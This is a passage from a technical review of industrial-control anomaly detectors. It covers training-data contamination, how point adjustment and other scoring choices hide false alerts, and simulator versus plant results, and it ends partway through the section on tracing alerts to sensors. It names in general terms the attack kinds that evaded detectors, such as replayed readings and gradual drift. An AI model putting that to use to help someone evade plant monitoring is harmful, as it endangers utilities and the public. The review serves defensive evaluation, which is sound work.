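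Updating the model can also make detection worse even when its predictions improve, so prediction error alone can't show whether an update helped. Shi and colleagues added a small trainable component to GDN, which reduced its prediction error on normal HAI data by 27.3%. When they refitted the reference to the new model's residuals, recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 67% to 50%. With the old reference, it rose to 72%.

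### Attacks in the training data

Attack readings can also get into the training data when engineers build or retrain a detector, either because they export the wrong period from the historian or because nobody noticed the attack. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested eleven detectors on SWaT with three kinds of contamination. They added randomly chosen attack readings to the normal training data, added the attack readings closest to the normal average, or added noise to some of the normal readings. The contamination ranged from 1% to 10% of the clean training data.

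The random attack readings reduced detection performance the most overall. An LSTM autoencoder had the best F1 on clean data, 0.881, but these readings cut it to about 0.440 at 1%. For most detectors, 1% was about 2,800 readings, or 46 minutes at one reading a second.

| Detector | What its score measures | F1 with clean training data | Largest fall in F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder | Reconstruction error over 30 readings | 0.881 | 0.442 |
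| Local outlier factor | How sparse the training data are around a reading | 0.876 | 0.660 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error of one reading | 0.867 | 0.302 |
| Nearest neighbours | Distance to the fifth-closest training reading | 0.848 | 0.648 |
| PCA | Distance from the main directions of variation | 0.813 | 0.045 |
| Isolation forest | How easily random splits isolate a reading | 0.733 | 0.000 |

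A little contamination can strongly affect the nearest-neighbour method, because five similar attack readings in the training data are enough to make the next one look normal. A small share of attack readings shifts PCA's main directions less, because they depend on the whole dataset. The added noise had little effect on any detector, but Ozbek and colleagues tested it at only one strength.

The experiment probably overstates the damage from a typical mistake. For all but the LSTM autoencoder, Ozbek and colleagues split the data at random, so one second of an attack could enter the training data and the next second the test data. These detectors were tested on attacks they had seen labelled as normal. An operator who accidentally trained a detector on one old attack might still detect a different one. On the other hand, Ozbek and colleagues set their thresholds using clean, labelled examples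 of attacks, which few plants have.

For an operator who has to retrain often and cannot check every hour of data, PCA's small loss under contamination may matter more than the LSTM autoencoder's higher score with clean training data. Contamination of 1% was enough to halve the best F1, whereas SWaT's long attack fills about 70% of the 12-hour window.

### Asking a technician

DAICS, Abdelaty and colleagues' detector, was an early attempt to let people decide what counts as normal. It predicts sensor readings with a neural network and checks pump and valve states against a list of combinations seen in training, 146 for SWaT and 2,001 for WADI. When a technician marks an alert as false, DAICS adds the new combination to the list or retrains the part of the network for the affected sensors. Retraining uses 32 readings and takes less than a second, and the technician does not need to understand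 the model.

On SWaT, this feedback reduced false alerts from 1,251 to 645 and raised F1 from 0.777 to 0.889. On WADI, false alerts fell from 684 to 226 and F1 rose from 0.562 to 0.804. These improvements required an average of 6.6 interventions an hour on SWaT and 5.3 on WADI. The SWaT rate is about 158 interventions a day, which exceeds the process-industry target of at most 144 alarms a day for one operator across the whole plant.

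Abdelaty and colleagues assume that the technician can recognise a false alert. That assumption is reasonable just after planned maintenance, but false alerts are much harder to recognise when a reading changes for no known reason. If a technician mistook an attack for a new pumping schedule, DAICS would add the attacker's combination of pumps and valves to its list and accept it the next time.

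## How test scores can hide false alerts

A detector can have a high F1 and still raise hundreds of false alerts, as DAICS did on SWaT, because the usual scores count readings rather than alerts. Many researchers also adjust a detector's output before scoring it, which makes the score an even poorer guide to the workload the detector would create for operators.

### Point adjustment

Point adjustment credits a detector with catching every reading in an attack if it flags at least one of them, but leaves the false positives unchanged.

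Suppose a record has 10,000 readings, including one attack that lasts 1,000 readings. A detector flags one reading during the attack and nine isolated readings at other times.

| | Without adjustment | With adjustment |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 1 | 1,000 |
| False positives | 9 | 9 |
| Recall | 0.1% | 100% |
| Precision | 10% | 99.1% |
| F1 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

An operator would receive ten alerts from this detector, nine of them false, although its adjusted precision is 99%.

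*Navigating the Metric Maze* (2023) explains that the adjustment is meant to reflect how an operator who gets an alert about any part of an attack can examine the record and find the rest. That is a fair reason not to penalise the detector for the readings it missed. But the adjustment counts every reading in a detected attack as a success, while a false alert counts only for the readings it flagged, so precision no longer measures the share of alerts that are correct.

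A long attack is also easy to detect by luck. A detector that flags 0.5% of readings at random has a 99.3% chance of flagging at least one reading in a 1,000-reading attack. In the example, it would produce about 45 false positives, giving it an adjusted precision of 96% and an F1 of 0.98.

*Towards a Rigorous Evaluation of Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2021) showed this on the public datasets. With point adjustment, random scores reached an F1 of 0.969 on SWaT and 0.965 on WADI, as good as the best published detectors. Without it, they reached 0.216 and 0.109. The 0.216 on SWaT is about what a detector would get by flagging every reading, since 12% precision and 100% recall give an F1 of 0.21.

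SWaT is especially vulnerable because one attack makes up 63% of its attack readings (Wolsing, 2026, *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research*). A single flag during that attack gives a detector an adjusted recall of 63%. If the detector missed every other attack and flagged 1% of normal readings, it would still have an adjusted precision of about 90% and an F1 of 0.74.

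Several variants reduce the credit for lucky hits. *Towards a Rigorous Evaluation* proposes PA%K, which gives credit for the whole attack only if the detector flags at least K% of it. With K at 20, the detector in the example would need 200 flags instead of one. Another variant gives credit only if the first flag comes within a set time of the attack's start. *TimeSeriesBench* (2024) keeps the adjustment but counts each attack as one event. In its illustration, the ordinary method gives a precision of 0.8 despite two false alarms, because one of the attacks is long.

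Many researchers now criticise point adjustment, but some still use it. Lyu (2026), in *Did We Actually Fix It?*, describes it as the default for years. *Future of Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) strongly advises against it but says the field has not agreed on a replacement. *PaAno* (2026) drops it, as do Bommireddy and colleagues. *Detecting the Undetectable* (2026) still lists it among three "widely adopted" measures, but also reports plain F1 and a version of PA%K. None of these papers counts how many others use point adjustment, so its exact share in 2025 and 2026 is uncertain.

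Older point-adjusted scores also appear in newer papers' comparison tables. Bommireddy and colleagues list their SWaT result beside baselines from two earlier papers, only one of which used point adjustment. They warn against comparing the numbers directly, but someone who reads only the table could easily make that comparison.

### Readings, ranges and events

Even without point adjustment, the score depends on what researchers count. Take an invented record of 200 minutes with one reading a minute and two attacks:

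| Minutes | What happens | What the detector flags |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Normal operation | One isolated reading |
| 21–60 | First attack | Minutes 31–60 |
| 61–90 | Recovery from the first attack | All 30 minutes, continuing the same alert |
| 121–130 | Second attack | Nothing |
| 133–135 | Just after the second attack | All three minutes, a late alert |
| 170 | Normal operation | One isolated reading |

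The operator receives four alerts. Two respond to attacks, one of them late, and two are false by any standard.

Point-based scoring gives 30 true positives, 20 missed attack readings and 35 false positives, 30 of which come from the recovery period.

Range-based scoring treats each attack and each alert as an interval. In a simple version, recall is the average share of each attack that the alerts cover. Here they cover 75% of one attack and none of the other, so recall is 37.5%. Precision is the average share of each alert that falls within an attack. That share is 50% for the long alert and 0% for the other three, so precision is 12.5%. Fuller versions also give credit for detecting an attack at all. If that credit made up half of each attack's score, recall would rise to about 44%.

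Event-based scoring counts whole attacks and whole alerts. Under the strict labels, the detector finds one of two attacks, and one of its four alerts counts as real. If researchers also accept alerts up to 15 minutes after an attack, the detector finds both attacks, and two of its four alerts count as real.

| Measure | Precision | Recall | F1 | F1 without the two isolated false alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
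| Point-based | 46% | 60% | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| Point-adjusted | 53% | 80% | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Range-based, overlap only | 12.5% | 37.5% | 0.19 | 0.30 |
| Event-based, strict | 25% | 50% | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Event-based, 15 minutes allowed | 50% | 100% | 0.67 | 1.00 |

The F1 for the same output ranges from 0.19 to 0.67. The last column matters more for operators. Removing the two isolated false alerts would halve the number of alerts but raise the point-based F1 by only 0.01, because each false alert lasts one reading. A designer who tuned the detector to this score would have little reason to remove the false alerts and a strong reason to shorten the recovery alert, even though the operator might want that alert.

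Event-based scores depend heavily on the length of the period after an attack in which alerts don't count as false. Wolsing allows one minute, as in the tests of GeCo, and cites other researchers who ignored the hour after each attack. On SWaT, ignoring that hour would remove more than half of the false-alert episodes that Kim and colleagues' detector started outside attacks.

The choice of measure can reverse the ranking of real detectors. On SWaT, Wolsing compared Kim and colleagues' neural network with TABOR, which combines several statistical models. The network missed the longest attack, so its point-based recall was far below TABOR's, but it scored well above TABOR on measures that give each attack equal weight. It found more attacks than TABOR but raised more false alerts, so an operator would need both counts to choose between them. On a gas-pipeline dataset, where each attack is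 a set of individual network packets, one of two other detectors scored better than the other on every measure.

Wolsing notes that these results agree with a study that Fung and colleagues presented at the ESORICS security conference in 2022. They compared detectors based on reconstruction and prediction, and found that which detectors were best depended on whether they were scored with range-based measures or point-based F1. Performance did not depend closely on the network architecture. Someone choosing a detector may therefore learn more by adding a second measure than by testing more architectures.

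Few researchers have adopted the newer measures that account for time. In a survey of 609 papers that Wolsing draws on, first published in 2023 as *SoK*, only 16 papers used them, and 89.8% of the measures were point-based. Only 48 papers reported how long detection took. The average paper tested its detector on 1.3 datasets, so most rankings are based on one plant and one kind of score.

### Repeated runs and favourable test conditions

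Researchers can still get flattering scores after replacing point adjustment. Lyu gave random detectors several attempts and kept only the best result, much as a researcher might train a model repeatedly and publish the best run. He then checked how often this result reached at least 90% of the best score from six real detectors. The main test used 250 single-channel recordings with one anomaly each.

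| Measure | One attempt | Best of 10 | Best of 41 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affiliation F1, based on the time between alerts and attacks | 11% | 60% | 98% |
| AUC, as used earlier for Blakely's and Shi and colleagues' results | 4% | 25% | 60% |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 2% | 5% | 8% |

Random flags score low on the precision-recall measure because their precision stays close to the share of readings that are anomalous, typically 0.34% in these recordings. They score high on affiliation F1 even on one attempt, typically 0.68. Plant data have more channels and more attacks, so the percentages may differ, but researchers should still report how many runs they made.

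Subtracting the score that a random detector would get makes generous measures easier to interpret. *Toward a Scalable and Adaptive Evaluation Measure for Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2026) uses this correction, which comes from research on clustering:

adjusted score = (score − random score) / (maximum score − random score)

If a detector had an affiliation F1 of 0.80 and a random one had 0.68, the adjusted score would be (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38.

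The choice of threshold can also make a detector look better than it is. Lyu describes a common procedure in which researchers try many thresholds on the test data and report the best F1 score. An operator without labelled attacks cannot choose a threshold this way.

Precision also rises with the share of attacks in the test data. Bommireddy and colleagues tested on 2,080 normal windows and 546 attack windows, so attacks made up 21% of the windows, compared with 12% of the readings in SWaT's attack record. With the larger share, the hypothetical detector from the first section would have a precision of 95% instead of 91%, but it would raise just as many false alerts per hour of normal operation.

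### Attacks left out of training

Supervised detectors, which train on labelled attacks as well as normal operation, often have detection rates above 99% in published tests. Kus, Wolsing and colleagues (2022) suspected in *A False Sense of Security?* that these detectors were recognising attacks they had already seen. Researchers usually split a dataset at random, so the same types of attack appear in both the training and the test data.

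Kus and colleagues tested three published detectors on 274,628 network packets from a gas-pipeline testbed, about 22% of them from attacks. The detectors were a random forest (a set of decision trees), a support vector machine and a recurrent neural network. The dataset has 35 types of attack in seven categories. Kus and colleagues removed one type or category at a time from the training data, retrained the detectors, and measured how many of the removed attacks the detectors caught. They repeated each test on five splits of the data.

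The random forest's recall for malicious changes to control parameters fell from 97.8% to 2.2% when it had not trained on that category. The neural network's recall for commands that changed the state of equipment likewise fell from 90.3% to 6.3%. Even without training on packets that misused function codes, both detectors still found almost all of them, probably because another category in the training data also contained codes that never occur in normal operation.

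Three types of attack sent false pressure readings. Two of them used impossible values, such as 6.9 × 10³¹, and the detectors caught these without having trained on them. The third mostly used values within the normal range, and recall for it fell sharply when Kus and colleagues left it out of the training data.

Precision barely changed, falling by at most 1.6 percentage points for the neural network and rising slightly for the other two detectors. An attack that a detector misses completely has no effect on its precision. In a related test, Kus and colleagues trained the random forest on one category of attack at a time. Its false-positive rate fell from 0.2% to about zero, so a buyer who looked only at false alerts would have preferred this version, even though it missed most attacks from other categories.

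These results cover only three detectors, all of them supervised and applied to network traffic. A detector trained only on normal process data cannot memorise attacks in the same way, though its designers can still tune its threshold or other settings to the attacks in the test data. Kus and colleagues also note that detectors trained only on normal data generally detect attacks less well and produce more false positives than supervised ones. A comparison on familiar attacks therefore favours supervised detectors, whose ability to recognise those attacks may not help against new ones.

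### Naming the behaviour

A yes-or-no score also doesn't measure whether a detector can tell one kind of attack from another. Kampourakis and colleagues argue that operators need to know the kind of attack because a sudden spike may require an immediate safety shutdown, while a slow drift may require recalibration over several hours.

A random forest was trained to classify windows of 60 readings, first as normal or attack and then by the main behaviour during the attack: drift, spike, oscillation, repetition or switching. Its performance was measured by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for each class.

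| Dataset | Normal or attack | Naming the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| SWaT | 85.44% | 37.84% |
| WADI | 85.21% | 42.92% |
| HAI | 76.67% | 58.01% |

The fall on SWaT does not mean the classifier missed more attacks. Kampourakis and colleagues caution that the second task is harder, that its score averages over different classes, and that its labels come from their own formulas. Macro F1 also gives rare classes as much weight as common ones. A classifier that never recognised one of five classes could not exceed a macro F1 of 80%, even if that class covered only a few windows.

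The labels also have little independent support. Two of the researchers checked 60 windows by eye and agreed with the formulas on 98.3% of them, but they had designed the formulas themselves. The results do support the narrower conclusion that an F1 of 85% for detecting attacks gives little indication of whether the same classifier could help an operator choose a response.

### What a paper needs to report

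Readers can recover the false-positive rate from a paper's precision, its recall d and the share of attacks π in the test data. Rearranging the base-rate formula gives

f = π / (1 − π) × d × (1 − precision) / precision

This works even with point adjustment if precision and recall are both adjusted, because the adjustment does not change the number of false positives. It does not work if the paper gives only F1.

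Lee and colleagues' model had 97% precision and 72% recall on SWaT, where attacks make up 12% of the test data. The formula gives a false-positive rate of about 0.3%. If the model made one decision a second, it would produce about 262 false positives a day, but only about four false alerts if those came in runs of 60. With one decision every ten seconds, it would produce about 26 false positives a day. Estimating the workload from these three percentages therefore also requires knowing how often the model makes a decision and whether its false positives come in runs.

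To let a reader estimate alerts per day, a paper needs to state:

- The number of false alerts and the hours of normal operation in which they occurred. Twelve false alerts in 96 hours would be three a day.
- The time between decisions and the rule for combining flagged readings into alerts, including any minimum duration.
- How long after an attack an alert still counts as a detection or goes uncounted, and how many alerts fell within that time.
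- How the researchers chose the threshold, whether they used attack labels to do so, and how many runs they made.
- Which attacks, channels or periods they left out.

Publishing the full counts of true and false positives and negatives would also help, because readers can calculate all the usual point-based scores from them. In the survey Wolsing uses, only 9.7% of papers did so. A paper could also give recall at a fixed alert budget, so readers can compare detectors at the same workload.

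Wolsing recommends using several measures and plotting each detector's alerts beside the attacks. Publishing the start and end time of every alert would be better still. Readers could then apply their own plant's rules for merging alerts and judging late ones, and count how many alerts would have reached an operator each day.

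## How detectors perform on a working plant

A detector that does well on simulated data may catch far fewer attacks on a physical plant. In October 2026, Blakely, a researcher at Argonne National Laboratory, tested this by running 11 detectors on two processes with the same artificial disturbances. One was the Tennessee Eastman process, a public simulation of a chemical plant with 53 channels. The other was the sodium test loop, a physical facility with 143 channels.

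### The same disturbances in a simulator and a plant

Blakely took readings from normal operation, altered some of them, and checked whether detectors trained on the unaltered readings flagged the changes. He derived nine disturbances from a safety analysis of the facility. One imitates an operator who makes small, occasional set-point changes, and another shifts related channels together so that the physical relations between them still hold. Two need equipment that the simulated process lacks, so only seven ran on both the facility's readings and the simulation.

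A fixed offset could be trivial on one instrument and large on another, so Blakely scaled each disturbance to the range of the channel it altered. He used four levels of severity. At the mildest, the altered values vary about as much as the channel's normal readings. At the second, which his main results use, their standard deviation is a sixth of the permitted range. For one simulator channel, this raised the standard deviation from about 5% of the range to about 17%. The values stay within the range, so they do not trigger a limit alarm set to that range.

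Blakely fixed the false-positive rate at 0.1%, which is about three a day when a detector makes one decision every 30 seconds. He then measured each detector's recall on the disturbed readings. The table gives the best result from four classical detectors (PCA reconstruction, Hotelling's T², an isolation forest and a change-point detector) and from two neural ones (an autoencoder and an LSTM forecaster).

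| Disturbance | Plant, classical | Plant, neural | Simulator, classical | Simulator, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several thermocouples shifted together | 1.00 | 0.12 | not possible | not possible |
| Sensors fixed at one value | 1.00 | 0.10 | not possible | not possible |
| Oscillating flow | 0.06 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.34 |
| Imitation of an operator | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Unstable control loop | 1.00 | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
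| Related channels shifted together | 1.00 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| Noisier, less precise sensors | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.79 |
| Sensor drift with dropouts | 1.00 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Replayed readings | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In the simulator, the best classical detector flagged every disturbed reading in six of seven disturbances, while the best neural detector flagged about 90% or more in two. On the plant, the best classical detector flagged 100% in seven of nine disturbances, while the neural detectors exceeded 10% in only four. The classical detectors had one severe drop, from 100% in the simulator to 6% on the plant, for oscillating flow.

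No single classical detector was always the best, so a plant that wanted all seven perfect results might have to run several, and each would add its own false positives. Four detectors, each with a false positive rate of 0.1%, could together produce about 12 false positives a day.

The other five detectors look for broken relations between channels or learn which channels influence which. On the plant, the best of them matched the classical family on only three disturbances. The three that learn influences were also the slowest to score new readings, and Blakely had to limit them to at most 30 channels.

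A simple limit alarm, also tested on the plant, raised no false alarms, but for most disturbances it flagged nothing below the most severe level. Even at that level, its median recall was only 0.11.

### How far the plant results can be trusted

Blakely's results show that high recall in a simulator is poor evidence of high recall on a plant. They do not establish how many attacks an operator would miss, because he counted individual readings rather than whole events. Suppose a disturbance lasts 30 minutes, or 60 readings. A detector with a recall of 0.12 would flag about seven of them, which could be enough to alert an operator. A detector with a recall of 0.01 would have a 45% chance of flagging at least one reading if the flags were independent. Flags tend to come in runs, so the real chance is probably lower.

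Blakely set the thresholds to give a 0.1% false-positive rate on the data that the detectors had trained on. That rate may not hold in service, because new data could push it far above 0.1%, as happened to four neural detectors on SWaT.

The test window also lay inside the training period. Blakely compared each disturbed window with an undisturbed copy, which is a fair test of whether a disturbance stands out from normal operation. It does not test how a detector trained this year would perform next year. A neural network can fit its training data more closely than PCA can, so the overlap may have affected the two families differently. Blakely did not measure the size of this difference.

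The study also cannot separate the effect of simulation from the effect of the process, because a chemical plant differs from a sodium loop even when both are physical. Blakely reduced this problem by altering only temperatures, pressures, flows and similar readings, along with the commands that control them. Comparing the sodium loop with a simulation of the same loop would separate the two effects better.

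The low neural scores come from just two models, whose settings Blakely never tuned. His autoencoder compressed the plant's 143 channels into a code of only four numbers, while Kravchik and Shabtai got their best results with a code half the size of the input. A larger code might have done better. The plant also ran at a steady state in 96.4% of the recorded segments, which suits PCA because it models fixed linear relations. Blakely expects neural detectors to have the advantage in plants that often start up, shut down or change products.

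He added the disturbances to recordings, so the plant's controllers never reacted to them. A real controller might compensate for a false command and make the deviation smaller, or its reaction might make the attack easier to detect. Attacks by someone who could test readings against the detector beforehand would also be harder to detect than any of these disturbances.

### Why rankings carried over better than rates

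The detectors' ranking changed less between the two processes than their recall did. At the 0.1% false-positive rate, about 22% of detector pairs switched order, whereas about half would have if the rankings were unrelated. Averaged over five false-positive rates, agreement this strong would occur by chance about one time in 41. With the second severity level alone, the chance is about one in six, so Blakely claims only a positive association.

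He does not establish why the rates fell, but noise could produce the same pattern. Suppose normal readings score 0 on average with a standard deviation of 1, and disturbed readings average 6 with detector A and 4 with detector B. If the plant's extra noise doubles the spread of all scores compared with the simulator, the threshold has to double to keep the false-positive rate at 0.1%.

| | Simulator | Noisier plant |
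|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 3.1 | 6.2 |
| Recall of detector A | 99.8% | 46% |
| Recall of detector B | 82% | 14% |

Both detectors lose most of their lead over the noise, but A stays ahead of B.

Some weaknesses also come from the detector itself and appear at any plant. The change-point detector, for example, missed a constant offset on the sodium loop and, at most severity levels, in the simulator. This may be why detector rankings agreed better between the two processes than between two disturbances on the same process. An operator choosing a detector from simulator results should therefore look for tests on many kinds of attack.

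### Why no detector caught replayed readings

Blakely does not explain why replayed readings defeated every family of detectors on both processes, but the detectors had trained on the full record of normal operation, so they had probably already learned those readings as normal.

A detector could still pick up a mismatch between the replayed channels and the live ones, as Kravchik and Shabtai's did on the BATADAL dataset, where water levels and flows keep changing. When a plant is running at a steady state, there is almost no mismatch to detect.

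Raman and colleagues point to challenge-response defences, in which a plant can deliberately create a mismatch by adding unpredictable changes to the data. For example, a controller could vary a pump's speed slightly at random times. A live flow meter would register these changes, but a recording from an hour earlier would not contain them.

### Thirty methods on a pilot plant

The gap between simulation and reality also appears with ordinary faults. In *Beyond Tennessee Eastman*, Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026) compared 26 deep-learning methods and four classical ones on the TEP simulation and on a small distillation plant in Straubing, Germany. The plant has 34 sensors and actuators and processed water, a mixture of butanol and water, and a group of ethers known as OME. The faults included clogging, overheating and operating errors, some of them natural and others induced by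 the researchers.

The average F1 fell from 0.859 on TEP to 0.532 on the plant, and no method exceeded 0.718 on any of the three liquids. Hartung and colleagues give three reasons. Sensor noise was 5 to 20 times higher than in the simulation. Faults developed gradually, whereas TEP's faults begin with a sudden step and last for the whole test run. The plant's controllers hid faults by correcting for them. If a heater becomes less effective, for example, its controller supplies more power and the temperature hardly changes. The fault appears in the power reading instead, so a detector needs to monitor the controllers' outputs as well as the quantities they control.

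Detectors' scores on the simulator were also misleadingly high. Hartung and colleagues cite a study in which an untrained neural network reached an F1 above 0.93 on TEP.

On the plant's data, the 30 methods had an average F1 of 0.43 for water, 0.54 for butanol and 0.63 for OME. A detector that flagged every reading would have an ordinary F1 of 0.40, 0.58 and 0.53, because faults made up 25%, 41% and 36% of the test readings. The comparison is rough because Hartung and colleagues used a version of F1 based on overlapping intervals, but it suggests that many of the methods would be of little use to an operator.

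### Classical and neural detectors on real data

Hartung and colleagues conclude that deep learning outperforms classical methods on real data, which seems to contradict Blakely. They report a mean F1 of 0.624 for the best deep methods and 0.562 for the best classical one. But the deep-learning figure uses whichever of the 26 deep methods scored best on each liquid, combining one method's scores on water and butanol with another's on OME, while the classical figure comes from a single method across all three. A fairer comparison uses the best single deep method, which averaged 0.590 in the supporting tables and cuts deep learning's lead from 0.062 to 0.028.

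The lead also depends on the measure. The four classical methods had the highest average area under the precision-recall curve of any group, at 0.384. A plant engineer who relied on the simulator would probably not have chosen the winning deep method, an LSTM forecaster, because it ranked 28th of 30 by F1 on TEP. It also ranked 28th on OME.

The studies probably disagree partly because they score detectors differently. Blakely allows at most one false positive per 1,000 normal readings, which favours detectors that almost never give a normal reading a high score. A detector can make many more false positives than that and still have a high F1, especially if a quarter or more of the readings are anomalous. Hartung and colleagues also searched for good settings for each method, with up to 24 hours of computing time, while Blakely used one configuration throughout.

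PCA can do badly too. In tests on SWaT that Raman and colleagues summarise, 64% of the alerts from a PCA detector were false, compared with 56% for a one-class support vector machine, 49% for an isolation forest and 35% for a nearest-neighbour method. But PCA did well in Kravchik and Shabtai's tests on data from the same testbed, after they removed unstable channels, so preparing the data may matter as much as choosing the method.

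A neural detector is worth its extra cost only if it catches more anomalies than PCA does on the plant's own data, at the same alert budget. Its published scores alone do not justify paying more.

### Lessons from running detectors at SWaT

Raman and colleagues describe their experience with detectors in SWaT, a water treatment testbed that they call an "operational plant". It treats real water with real pumps, and live tests there reveal problems that don't show up in recorded data. However, it has no customers and is far smaller than a city's waterworks.

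AICrit, a detector trained on data recorded in 2015, raised false alerts during a security exercise in 2020 for two reasons. In the 2015 data, the level in one tank had stayed between 800 and 1,000 mm, but during the exercise operators let it drop as low as 250 mm. This was a choice about how to run the plant, and somebody could have told the detector's owners about it in advance. The inlet valve, MV-101, had also slowed gradually with age, and took 12 to 15 seconds to open or close in 2020, up from 7 to 9.

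Faults in the data supply also caused false alerts. Lost or delayed packets can make a healthy plant look abnormal, so the team added a program between the historian and the detector that discards invalid packets.

Knowledge of the plant's layout improved detection. The team compared one autoencoder for all of SWaT with six smaller ones, each covering one stage. The six detected attacks better and needed less computing power. However, a separate model for each stage can flag an attack elsewhere as a local one, as Kim and colleagues' false positives showed.

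### Rule-based detectors at the 2017 hackfest

Hand-written rules produced few false alerts in the same plant. Adepu and Mathur's *Assessing the Effectiveness of Attack Detection at a Hackfest* reports on Water Defense, a detector that checks physical rules inside SWaT's controllers. One rule is that the flow meter must show flow when the inlet valve is open. Another compares a tank's measured level with the level expected from its inflow and outflow.

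Outside teams attacked the plant in 2016 and 2017. Water Defense detected 10 of 18 successful attacks (56%) in the first year and 21 of 31 (68%) in the second. It had detected 33 of 37 (89%) in earlier tests by its designers, Adepu and Mathur. The drop shows how much better a detector can perform when its designers also choose the attacks.

In 2017, a second copy of the same rules read its data from the historian and detected 24 of the 31 attacks. It caught three attacks that the copy in the controllers could not detect because they falsified the historian's records. Both copies missed all four attacks on the units that connect sensors to the controllers. Those attacks lasted only seconds, and the controllers kept using the last readings they had received.

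Neither copy raised a false alert while SWaT was running normally, but Adepu and Mathur do not say how many hours this covered or describe a formal count. They also mention that the inlet valve, MV-101, sometimes opened too slowly, which would raise an alert. They do not consider such an alert false because the valve really was misbehaving, but an operator looking for attacks would still have to investigate it. The same valve triggered AICrit's false alerts three years later, so the two detectors' results differ partly because their designers counted different things as false alerts.

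Rules also take work to write. Adepu and Mathur wrote theirs by hand for 42 sensors and actuators, and note that a commercial plant may have hundreds.

### The missing figures from live utilities

No water or power utility appears to have published a false-alert rate for a process-data detector in 2025 or 2026. Blakely's study used a research facility, and he set the false-positive rate in advance. Hartung and colleagues report F1 and precision-recall scores from a pilot plant, not false alerts per day. *NoBOOM* (2025), a collection of chemical-process datasets, comes closer to industrial conditions because it includes labelled data from a running process at the chemical company BASF. But BASF is not a utility, and the data don't show what alerts operators received from a detector in service.

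Hartung and colleagues cite a review which found that only 12% of the methods it covered had been applied to real industrial data, mainly because companies keep such data private. Utilities also have reason to withhold their detectors' alert records, which could help an attacker avoid detection.

A utility that reported no false alerts would still need to state how long it had monitored for them. It would need about three months without a false alert to support a claim of fewer than one a month.

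## Working out what caused an alert

Even a correct alert shows only that the readings are unusual. The operator still has to find the instrument or machine responsible and decide whether it has failed, a colleague has changed the process on purpose, or an intruder is interfering. The right response depends on the cause. Replacing a level sensor helps if the sensor has failed, but not if someone is falsifying its readings on the way to the controller.

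### Ranking sensors by residual

Attribution means estimating which sensor or actuator caused an alert. The simplest method ranks the channels by the size of their residuals, which the detector has already calculated. Suppose three linked sensors normally match and an autoencoder returns their mean. If an attacker changes the second reading and the three become (1.0, 2.0, 1.0), the residuals are −0.33, 0.67 and −0.33, and the falsified sensor ranks first. With only two sensors, as in the earlier example, the residuals are equal in size, so the sensors tie.

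The ranking can also put a healthy sensor first. GeCo's equation for SWaT's first tank predicts the level from the inflow and outflow. Suppose water enters at a rate of 2, the outflow pump is off, and an attacker sets the inflow reading to 0. The equation then predicts a rise of only 0.009 mm a second, but the level rises by 0.393 mm. The level sensor therefore gets a residual of 0.384 mm, although it is working correctly.

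Errors also spread through the plant itself, because controllers respond to a false reading by changing other flows and levels. *From Graphs to Gradients* (2026) analyses an attack on a feed tank's level sensor, in which downstream sensors register the effects of the resulting overflow. Its method learns which channels are linked but not which one influences the other, so someone who knows the control logic and the order of events still has to separate cause from effect.

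### Attribution on real and simulated attacks

In early tests, Kravchik and Shabtai found the attacked component among the few largest residuals for eight of ten SWaT attacks, and another team identified it in both attacks it tried. In 2024, Fung and colleagues tested 156 manipulations, 67 from real attacks on SWaT and WADI and 89 from the Tennessee Eastman simulation. For each of five detectors, they ranked the channels by residual at the moment the detector first flagged the manipulation.

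| Detector | Manipulations detected | Right component ranked first | Right component in the first ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive model (linear, one channel at a time) | 128 | 8% | 35% |
| PASAD (statistical, one channel at a time) | 130 | 18% | 47% |
| Convolutional network | 103 | 39% | 68% |
| Gated recurrent network | 86 | 30% | 72% |
| LSTM | 113 | 24% | 66% |

For the convolutional network, the manipulated component came 18.7% of the way down the list on average. In a plant with 51 channels, that would be ninth or tenth place, whereas a random order would put it 26th on average. The list narrows the search, but a technician who checked only the first entry would usually inspect the wrong component. The two detectors that model each channel separately did worst, probably because they cannot detect when a change in one component is a normal response to a change in another.

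Fung and colleagues also adapted eight attribution methods from other fields. Some, such as SHAP and LEMNA, alter the input many times and fit a simple model to the detector's responses. Others, such as saliency maps, calculate how strongly each input value affects the total error. These three methods nearly always beat residual ranking in artificial tests with a single altered input, but all three did worse than residual ranking in the attacks when compared at the moment of detection.

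Timing caused much of the problem. The neural detectors used the last 50 readings, so in the first seconds of an attack they were still working mostly with normal data. Much later, other components had reacted and also looked abnormal. Attribution usually worked best when detection came 50 to 99 readings after the attack began, but only 31 of the three neural detectors' 302 detections came then, with 146 earlier and 125 later.

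When Fung and colleagues used a window that began exactly when the attack did, LEMNA ranked the attacked component higher for the convolutional network, on average 11.2% of the way down the list instead of 24.6%. An operator does not know when an attack began, but can try several starting times afterwards on the data historian's records.

Accuracy also depended on the type of component. Residual ranking placed manipulated sensors about 15% of the way down the list, but manipulated actuators more than 30% of the way down. The other methods worked well for actuators with continuous settings but badly for on/off valves and pumps. A weighted average of residuals, saliency maps and LEMNA did better than any single method, and worked best 25 to 50 seconds after detection. A plant could therefore send the alert immediately and add the list of suspected components about half a minute later.

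Gradual attacks were much harder to trace. In five simulated cases, LEMNA's average position for the convolutional network was 11.7% when the attacker jumped straight to the false value and 55.1%, no better than a random order, when the attacker moved there gradually.

### Comparing with similar normal periods

A newer method tries to make the comparison with normal operation more realistic. Mishra, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection*, replace one sensor's readings with readings from a normal period when the other sensors looked similar, and measure how far the anomaly score falls:

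φⱼ = (1/K) Σₖ [f(W) − f(W with sensor j replaced from period k)]

Here W is the window, f is the detector's score and K is the number of similar periods (three in the main tests). The larger the average fall φⱼ, the more sensor j contributed to the alert.

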